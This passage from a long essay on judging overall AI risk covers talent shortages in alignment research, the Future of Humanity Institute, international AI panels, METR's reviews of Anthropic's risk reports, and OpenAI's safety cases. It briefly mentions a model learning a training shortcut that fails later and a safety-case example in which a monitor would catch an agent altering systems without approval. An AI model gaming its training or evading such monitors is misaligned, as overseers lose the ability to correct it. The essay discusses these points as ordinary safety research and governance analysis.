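| Connector | Link current experiments to theory, and choose experiments on the basis of original ideas | Low, except for people with a strong record |
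| Amplifier | Manage people and projects, and communicate, with enough technical knowledge to follow the research | Highest in organisations of 10 to 30 people |

One of the people behind the study later described a common request for 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Most small organisations had formed around one founder's ideas and had little use for someone with different ones.

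A reader objected that asking existing organisations about Connectors is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair because the interviews couldn't measure demand from organisations that didn't exist yet. It applies to integrators too. A team leader asked about hiring will think of the experiments the team hasn't had time to run, and judging the overall risk is usually someone else's responsibility.

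In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 more interviews, with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers still wanted Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work.

That may help people with breadth less than it seems to, because the two studies describe Connectors differently. The 2024 study describes them as people who build a bridge between experiments and theory, while the later one describes them as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which someone could do without knowing much about any neighbouring field. Neither description quite fits an integrator, who weighs other people's findings and may never start a line of research. But Yams and colleagues found that Connectors tend to know the literature well and to test their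 ideas in regular arguments with a network of other researchers, and an integrator would need both habits.

The people interviewed in 2025 also expected automation to raise the standard for human researchers. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and it later has to be rewritten. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work over the next two to five years. They expected to put more value on strategic judgment and on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones.

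If AI runs the experiments, the field will have a training problem, because newcomers will get less practice. According to the 2024 study, Iterators acquire taste by running many experiments, and with enough experience they often do well in jobs meant for Connectors. Checking an AI system's experiments might teach the same lessons, but nobody knows yet.

The most pressing shortage in 2025 was of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision and look for recommendations from colleagues they already trust. This probably makes it harder to hire from other fields, because an economist's referees may be excellent judges of economists but unknown to the person hiring.

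MATS Research makes six recommendations, one of which is to give researchers a broad strategic view. They would learn about forecasting and the economics of computing power. They would also learn which threats are plausible, which research addresses them, and what each approach assumes, which is close to integrative judgment. The other five recommendations are about assessing candidates and giving them practice with large codebases or government. MATS now offers a Strategy and Forecasting track, but it is one of seven, so applicants choose the broad view as a specialty.

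Both studies report employers' impressions, and employers may be wrong about what they will need. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the later study's author replied that MATS had not formally checked. The author thought that the three types still seemed useful, but that the emphasis was moving away from pure Iterators.

### A different shortage of generalists

In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in the post *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field badly needed more generalists. They meant programme managers, founders, chiefs of staff, and people who run operations or bring others into the field, not the integrators that the title might suggest.

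According to a post that also advertised the Generator Residency, a new training programme for generalists, about 20 research fellowships would train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven fellowships for other kinds of work would train around 300. The post also reports, on partly anecdotal evidence, that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five met the core requirements. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the projects of the residency's first group, which included workshops for professionals entering the field, a directory of talent, and support for university groups.

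The shortage may well be serious, but filling it would not supply integrators. Someone can be very good at running a conference or hiring a team without being able to tell how a gap in an agent's log changes the risk of releasing the agent. In MATS's terms, most of these people are Amplifiers. Topaz and colleagues think a good programme manager needs an independent view of the field to spot valuable opportunities, so there is some overlap between the roles. But they also say the field already has many people who are great at thinking about ideas, which, if anything, counts against a shortage of integrators.

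### Specialists who learn neighbouring fields

The most direct way to get someone with both breadth and depth is to broaden a good specialist's knowledge. This has worked in other sciences. In *Should We Train Scientific Generalists?*, Sarma (2014) notes that many theoretical physicists retrained in biology after their doctorates and helped build computational biology and theoretical neuroscience.

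Specialists who broaden their work give up time and recognition. Their papers in a new field tend to have less impact at first, and Collins spent decades among gravitational wave physicists before he could pass as one of them. An integrator can manage with less immersion, but yams and colleagues found that people who reason well about AI safety learned mostly by doing a lot of it, in conversation with others who were already good at it. For Connectors, they recommend treating a fellowship more like a medical residency than a bootcamp and giving less weight to short-term output.

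An advantage of this route is that an employer can look at the person's record in their first field. A cryptographer who has spent ten years finding flaws in other people's systems has shown some judgment, at least about cryptography. The employer still has to find out whether that judgment carries over to alignment research.

### Training generalists from the start

Sarma proposes training generalists during their PhDs. Students would complete an ordinary PhD but pass at least five qualifying exams, the tests that American doctoral students take before they concentrate on research. The first would be in their own department, and the other four would take six to eight months each, so the programme would last about as long as a combined medical degree and PhD. While preparing for each exam, students would attend the department's seminars and perhaps a research group's meetings. They might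 also write a historical essay connecting the fields, for example on how biologists came to study natural selection with mathematics.

The idea is old. Sarma cites a 1949 article in *Science* by Bode, Mosteller, Tukey and Winsor on educating scientific generalists.

Graduates would know the basic vocabulary, tools and culture of five subjects well enough to appreciate specialists' work and explain it to others, but Sarma doesn't claim they would be experts in all five. Sarma concedes that a qualifying exam adds little research maturity and that one can only speculate about what these graduates would achieve. Many would probably end up as ordinary specialists, just as many people with both a medical degree and a PhD become either pure clinicians or pure researchers.

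A bigger weakness for judging AI risk is that the five exams test five subjects separately. A student could pass machine learning in the spring and economics in the autumn without asking what one implies for the other. The essay would help, and so might a version of a Caltech exam that Sarma describes. Students there prepare 100 questions on computation and the brain over a year, and five professors then examine them together. In a similar exam on AI, a security specialist and an economist could together question candidates about a real release decision.

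The programme would also be slow. If an ordinary PhD takes five years, this one would take about seven, so a student who started in 2027 would finish in about 2034, when some of their knowledge of machine learning would be out of date. Sarma suggests quicker alternatives, such as a fellowship that rotates people with doctorates through several laboratories. Given how quickly AI is changing, the fellowship looks like the better option.

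### Bringing in established outsiders

The UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research by people from many disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. They are asking, among other things, what developers can gain by deciding what an AI system remembers, which employers cannot do with human employees.

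In his talk *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving argues for bringing people from other disciplines into alignment research. People have tried only a few angles on alignment, so a new one may be more likely to change the whole problem than it would be in a mature field. His example of such a change is public-key cryptography, which grew from a few core ideas, including the observation that some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. To attract people who might have such ideas, alignment researchers should describe their problems in the language of each discipline and state what each description leaves out.

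Irving also expects that one new idea won't be enough, and wants the Alignment Project to "act as glue" so that researchers know how their work connects to the rest. For example, scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge a model's answers during training. A model might still learn a shortcut that scores well in training and fails later. Researchers who study a model's internal workings might catch some of these shortcuts, but they need somebody to tell them which behaviour counts as bad. If each group knows what the other can supply, partial success in both may be enough.

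This plan gives the field breadth without requiring it of any one person. Bergemann and Morris can remain economists, while the programme's staff connect their results to everyone else's. Integrating research would prepare the staff well for judging overall risk, though they wouldn't have to judge any particular model.

The arrangement also looks fragile. The UK AI Security Institute had promised to open another round in the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year. Irving and others from the institute's alignment team have moved to Resolution, a new nonprofit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders argue that different lines of research should share one organisation, because groups that exchange ideas every six months will get very few exchanges (six in three years) if superintelligence is only a few years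 away. Research directors will have a lot of autonomy, to preserve the focus of small teams.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, so money is not the obstacle to training people with breadth. But Resolution is bringing together people who already have breadth, and does not currently plan to recruit anyone who needs substantial mentoring. Its founders concede that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere.

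Anthropic is trying a version of this route inside a company. Its residency, which stopped taking applications on 22 November 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers, who need no background in machine learning. Placements last between six weeks and six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic's reason is that as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on people who can set an agenda and tell which questions deserve the effort. This matches the prediction from the 2025 interviews.

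The design only partly fits that reason, because residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. They will also learn the field from a mentor at the company, and may pick up its assumptions along with its methods. A philosopher who works on imposed risk would probably not qualify.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

For 19 years, researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics worked in the same rooms at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and admits that the account is not unbiased.

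For its first few years, the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They met mostly to discuss ideas, often at large whiteboards, and seldom to plan. The institute valued good ideas and interest in other disciplines much more than credentials or keeping to one's own field. New researchers got contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% were offered a chance to stay on. Sandberg says this let the institute take a chance on people who might not work out.

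Some of the results are the kind an integrator should produce. The insurer Amlin asked whether it was dangerous for the whole industry to rely on the same few models of catastrophe risk, since one error could then hurt every company at once. This is a common-cause failure, and by 2015 the joint project had produced a way to score it. Sandberg and two colleagues also studied estimates of very unlikely disasters, and pointed out that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can exceed the probability being estimated. Suppose researchers estimate a risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that their argument is wrong, and the risk would then be one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 10 million, which is 100 times their estimate.

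Even this institute had trouble finding people with breadth. Many applied, but Sandberg writes that candidates often seemed too focused on narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute therefore began a Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years to work there and learn from its mix of fields. Senior people from other disciplines were nearly impossible to hire because the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy.

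The institute grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising funds. Its researchers gradually left, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Sandberg mentions one small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. A £13.3 million grant went largely unspent.

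Sandberg also blames the institute for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages, and keeping its informal structure for too long as it grew. The faculty might describe this differently. Either way, the institute had money and ideas but depended on a host organised around a single discipline.

The institute's record doesn't show whether training can produce integrators. Because 70% of researchers left after their first contract, its success may have come from selection rather than training, and one member told Sandberg that it depended on having the right people, who are rare. Producing influential ideas is also different from judging risk accurately, which would be much harder to demonstrate.

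### What breadth costs

People who broaden their expertise often get less recognition as a result. Small organisations want help with the founder's idea, and the funders in the 2024 study preferred proposals in a few established directions over speculative new ones. A specialist who spends two years studying neighbouring fields will also have fewer results in their own.

The opposite danger is ending up with people who have breadth but little else. One person told yams and colleagues that the field had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Many applicants to MATS wanted to be Connectors, but few employers wanted inexperienced ones. A weak Iterator's experiments fail visibly, whereas someone with a sweeping theory of AI risk may go for years without encountering evidence that could refute it. The interviewees mostly agreed that recognising a good Connector takes extended conversations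 with several experts, usually over weeks.

Those experts are the same people who are too busy to mentor. If each of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort had a second mentor from another branch who gave as much time as the first, the 100 or so mentors would have to supervise 240 pairings instead of 120, or MATS would have to admit half as many fellows.

This training is easier to provide if only a few people need it. A company with hundreds of researchers may need only a handful of integrators, and it could choose them from specialists who have a strong record and have shown curiosity about other fields. They would need less supervision than students, and their depth in one subject would make them somewhat less likely to be shallow in others. They would also give up the most by leaving their own research, so the company would probably have to promise them a post as an integrator before they started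 training.

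## Panels, risk reports and outside reviews

A trained integrator still needs evidence, colleagues who may object, and someone who has to respond to the verdict. Several institutions already provide some of this. International panels survey AI research for governments, developers publish reports on the risks of their own models, and outside evaluators review those reports. We can compare them by asking which fields their members come from, what evidence they can see, how they handle disagreement, whether they reach a verdict, and who has to act on it.

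### Two international panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition, which came out in February. Outside reviewers and an advisory panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers control the content. They sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and summarise the evidence on each. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. They don't combine the risks into one overall judgment or make policy recommendations.

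The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the United Nations, and no country has more than two members. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts. It synthesises existing research, and no UN body has to approve its findings.

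The panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July, only four months after that meeting. The report covers seven domains, from technical trends and economics to human rights and child safety, which is probably broader than any AI company's risk report. But the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so even an assessment of everything within it would leave out part of the overall risk.

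The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in every detail. They write that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Almost anyone could agree with that sentence, because "may" is compatible with very different estimates, including those of the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who differed about eightfold on the chance of extinction from AI. A panel that agrees on its text one sentence at a time can also face the discursive dilemma, in which a majority accepts each premise but no majority accepts the conclusion.

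The closest thing to an overall verdict came in the press release, in which the United Nations (2026) quoted Ressa as calling the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" too high. Ressa was speaking personally, and the panel as a whole has not made that judgment. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

A government that hears the same warning from both panels should not count it as two independent opinions, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and both draw largely on the same published research. The UN panel even uses the phrase "evidence dilemma", which appeared earlier in the first International AI Safety Report, for the problem that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on.

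The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a way to state findings precisely without hiding disagreement among experts. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combines the two into a level of confidence. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2021 it concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. That estimate combined the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, modern temperature records and evidence about ancient climates, which shows that a large panel can integrate findings from several fields.

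The climate panel had decades of research on one well-defined quantity, and it spends roughly six years on each full assessment. Nobody has an equivalent quantity for AI. Still, a minister would learn more from "limited evidence, low agreement" beside a claim about losing control of AI than from the word "may".

### How Anthropic argued that automated research was a low risk

Companies know much more about their own models than either panel does, and they have to reach verdicts to decide on releases. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on automated research and development (R&D), which covers the danger that AI could take over scientific work and speed it up so much that people could not manage the results. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models.

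METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, examined that section. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how the argument worked:

1. Opus 4.6 did so well on most tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.
2. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.
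3. Anthropic inferred that the model was not close to fully automating AI research.
4. Anthropic treated AI research, the field it understands best, as an early indicator for other sciences. If the model couldn't automate AI research, the risk of its automating anything else was low for now too.

The survey could not support much of this. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 40% or at one in a million. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

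Five of the 16 had first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But because Anthropic asked only the people with worrying answers to reconsider, the follow-up could not correct a reassuring answer from anyone who had misread the question.

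The wording may have pushed answers the same way, because the most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that such answers are poorly calibrated.

METR's other objections concerned the reasoning. AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, so ruling out full automation does not rule out that danger. For example, models might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the overall direction.

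Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. METR thought the claim was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in those fields. This step in the argument needed the broadest expertise.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the public having used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic made its judgment in February, before those months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but its published argument didn't support it well enough.

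### The original and updated reviews

METR wrote two versions of this review, and the difference between them shows what outside criticism changed. The original assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version accounts for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, so it drops two complaints.

One complaint, METR explains, was that Anthropic had counted an employee who never directly answered the crucial question as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. The other complaint was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was.

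Both versions accept the conclusion but call the evidence for it inadequate. METR recommends the original to readers, which is sensible because the update mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix. The corrections fixed two sentences, but fixing the survey would require running it again with better questions.

METR began the official review on 6 March and gave both versions to Anthropic on 27 April. By then Anthropic had given partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Anthropic could veto publication, though it let METR disclose that a review was under way. It did not veto or redact anything, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

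### The August report and the redacted evidence

By August 2026, the question had moved from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up, a possibility METR had accused the February report of missing. Anthropic's risk policy contains a threshold for this speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not on the project, explains that meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause of the increase.

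The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold.

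METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

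The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

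Nobody can tell from these data whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, so even with a fixed threshold, somebody has to judge which side the estimate falls on. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

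Interpreting the evidence also required knowledge beyond machine learning. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which seems hard to reconcile with the pace of progress only doubling. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra used a simple economic model to show that both figures could be roughly right. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the figure to about ten.

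These assumptions are rough, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. But the calculation is a good small example of integrative judgment, because it shows what a finding about staff productivity implies for a finding about model performance.

The public can check much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress, the details of what might slow research down, or the forecasts for future models. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to indicate where redactions mattered.

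They also can't see why METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI. They are like Hardwig's layperson, who has grounds to trust an expert but can't examine the expert's reasons.

Anthropic explained that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible, and anyone worried about a race between developers should take it seriously. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping these details secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety.

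### OpenAI's safety cases

METR could find the gaps in Anthropic's February argument because Anthropic had written it down. Writing the argument down is a requirement of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the origin of safety cases to safety-critical industries.

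A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. If the main claim is that an AI agent will not seriously damage a company's systems while staff use it, the supporting claims might be that the agent can't change important systems without approval, that a monitor would catch it if it tried, and that no single fault would defeat both protections. Separate specialist reports are likely to miss a shared fault, but in a safety case a reviewer can see the claim that rules it out and ask for the evidence.

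The format does not guarantee a good argument. A team told to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook a cause of failure, as the Reactor Safety Study did with fire. One remedy is to have a second team write the best case that the system is dangerous, which would serve the same purpose as dividing Carlsmith's question from both ends.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of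 AI ability brings new complexity.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Requiring a review at each stage improves on a single assessment before launch.

Who reviews the evidence matters as much as when they review it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main advisory role to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If safety cases follow the same route, everyone who must approve one will be an OpenAI leader or board member. They will have access to the evidence and the power to stop a release, but they will be judging an argument that their own company wants to be true.

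Laws give outsiders some leverage. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on transparency in advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. Regulators and journalists can at least compare the company's conduct with its published commitments.

### Research that nobody else has checked

Panels and companies also depend on the quality of the research they use. A panel of 40 people from every relevant field can still be wrong if the papers it synthesises are wrong and nobody has tried to reproduce them.

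*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that this is a serious problem. Safety research often has to show that a system won't do something, even when an attacker or the system itself is trying to cause a failure. This requires stronger checks than ordinary AI research, which tries to show that a system can do something and may need only a good average score on a benchmark. If a safety test has a success rate of 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% may matter most.

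In a July 2026 pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers on training from human feedback, safety testing, models' inner workings and robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, from which Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common.

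That conclusion is probably right, but the pilot is weak support for it. Navaie rated all ten papers alone, while also proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem. A more basic problem with the measure is that a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself, because other researchers usually have to read it before they can repeat the work. A finding that three teams later confirmed would still score zero. Searching for later replications of papers that are two or three years old would be a better test. Navaie plans a study of at least 30 papers with two raters each, which will help with the small sample and the single rater, but not with the timing.

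Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some detail, so alignment researchers do not generally hide the weaknesses of their work. But readers seldom learn whether anyone else has reproduced the results.

Navaie's proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification. It is meant to make claims easier to audit, not to certify that a system is safe. Scientific journals, AI companies, or funders such as the Alignment Project could make following the code a condition of publication or support. The code also has four levels of disclosure, so that others could check a claim without researchers publishing dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Anthropic and METR could have used a similar system for the redacted evidence.

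### Breadth, access and the power to act

| Institution | Fields | Evidence it can use | How it handles disagreement | Verdict | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Many | Mostly published research | Describes the range of views | None on overall risk | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Many, excluding military uses | Existing research | Seeks wording with broad support | None on overall risk so far | Nobody |
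| Anthropic's risk reports | The threats that its policy covers | The company's own data and staff | Colleagues comment and one official decides | Yes | Anthropic |
| METR's reviews | Mainly AI research and development | Much private data, on the company's terms | Lists objections by severity | Yes, on one threat | Nobody, though the company may respond |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Technical and operational safety | The company's own data and staff | Advisers recommend and leaders decide | Yes, on the next stage of use | OpenAI |

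The panels have the broadest scope but the least access. Better access would help them, but it would not lead them to give a verdict on overall risk, because their members have chosen, or are required by their mandates, to inform governments without telling them what to do. This restraint makes sense because governments with very different interests can all use a neutral survey of the evidence, and a panel that declared the risk unacceptable might lose the support of some of them. But a minister who wants to know how dangerous AI is overall will have to work it out from findings in seven domains.

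The companies have access and power, but their independence is doubtful. Outside review is supposed to supply that independence, and METR's record is encouraging. It took no payment from Anthropic, publicly criticised the company twice, and told readers when redactions affected its findings. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

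Yet METR works inside companies only with their permission, and it notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through the autumn assessment, which would have covered how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. The terms also vary. METR wrote the first draft of a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026), Anthropic could edit the text, and METR signed off on the result. The tests used ten business days of access, and Anthropic supplied much of METR's other evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks. That is a reasonable way to write part of a company's own system card, but it is much less independent than the November study.

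A government body with the right to see unredacted evidence could reduce this dependence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep useful details from other developers, and officials could read the report confidentially without exposing those details. They would still need someone who could interpret it.

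These cases partly support the argument for integrators. They suggest that existing institutions don't reliably provide sound judgments of overall risk. The panels don't reach one, and METR's reviews of Anthropic covered a single threat and not the sections on chemical and biological weapons. But many of the failures didn't come from a shortage of people with broad expertise. A specialist in survey design could have corrected most of the February questionnaire in an afternoon, and clearer disclosure rules would do more than training to address the redactions. Broad expertise was clearly missing in one place, the assumption that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other sciences.

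Speed may be the hardest problem for institutional reform to solve. A review as careful as METR's autumn study would take eleven weeks, longer than the gap OpenAI had planned between its assessment of GPT-6 Astra and the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Staffing is a smaller problem. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks for one threat at one company, so covering four threats at five companies with the same care would take about 560 person-weeks, or roughly 12 people working full time for a year. That would cost the industry little, but people who can do this work are scarce, and somebody would still have to combine the four reviews of each company.

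## Whether AI tools can do the integrating

The shortages of time and qualified reviewers might disappear if AI systems could do the reviewing. A single model already combines knowledge of machine learning, security, economics and philosophy. It could read every specialist's report in an afternoon, search for findings that undermine one another, and repeat the work for every company and release. AI systems can do much more than summarise. In 2026 they solved long-open problems across mathematics and computer science, including one of the Millennium problems. They may also be able to work out how four expert reports fit together, in which case nobody will need to train human integrators.

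AI might also broaden people's expertise. In Jones's model, if a tool halves what innovators have to learn at every point on the circle of knowledge, they can cover twice as much of the circle with the same effort. Breadth took 104 years to halve in the earlier worked example, so one such tool would reverse about a century of narrowing.

### What scientists have done with AI tools

Scientists who use AI have not spread out in this way so far. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and physics. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods, and it identified about 311,000, or 0.75%.

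Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the rest. Ambitious or well-funded people may have adopted AI sooner, which could explain these differences. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't prove AI caused it.

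To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that papers on similar subjects get similar numbers. They then compared how widely these numbers varied within batches of AI papers and within batches of other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

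The best explanation they found was the availability of data. AI use was concentrated on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding made little difference. The same tendency would be a problem in risk assessment. Benchmarks produce plenty of data about what a model can do, but evidence about rare catastrophes is scarce, so the analysis that AI makes easy could accumulate on the questions people already understand best.

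AI papers also had smaller teams, with about 5.6 authors instead of 6.9. AI seems to have saved labour more than it broadened anyone's expertise, because two thirds of the reduction was in junior scientists, who mostly run experiments and analyse data. Jones's model would also predict smaller teams if AI broadened each person's expertise. Hiring managers in alignment research expect a similar fall in demand for juniors.

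The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper and doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by that much. Some of it may also come from shared vocabulary, since papers that mention neural networks will look alike even if they study different things. Most of the AI in the study was older software, such as programs that classify images, which is very different from a chatbot that can explain any field on request. Hao and colleagues call their results for the years since 2023 preliminary, and Nee and colleagues found no clear change in breadth after 2022. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reviews this research and calls the evidence mixed.

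### Work with and without an answer key

AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence about its judgment than it seems, because people can check a proof. When an AI system writes a formal proof, a separate program verifies every step, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the system understood the theorem or was trying to deceive anyone. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually far less work than finding the proof.

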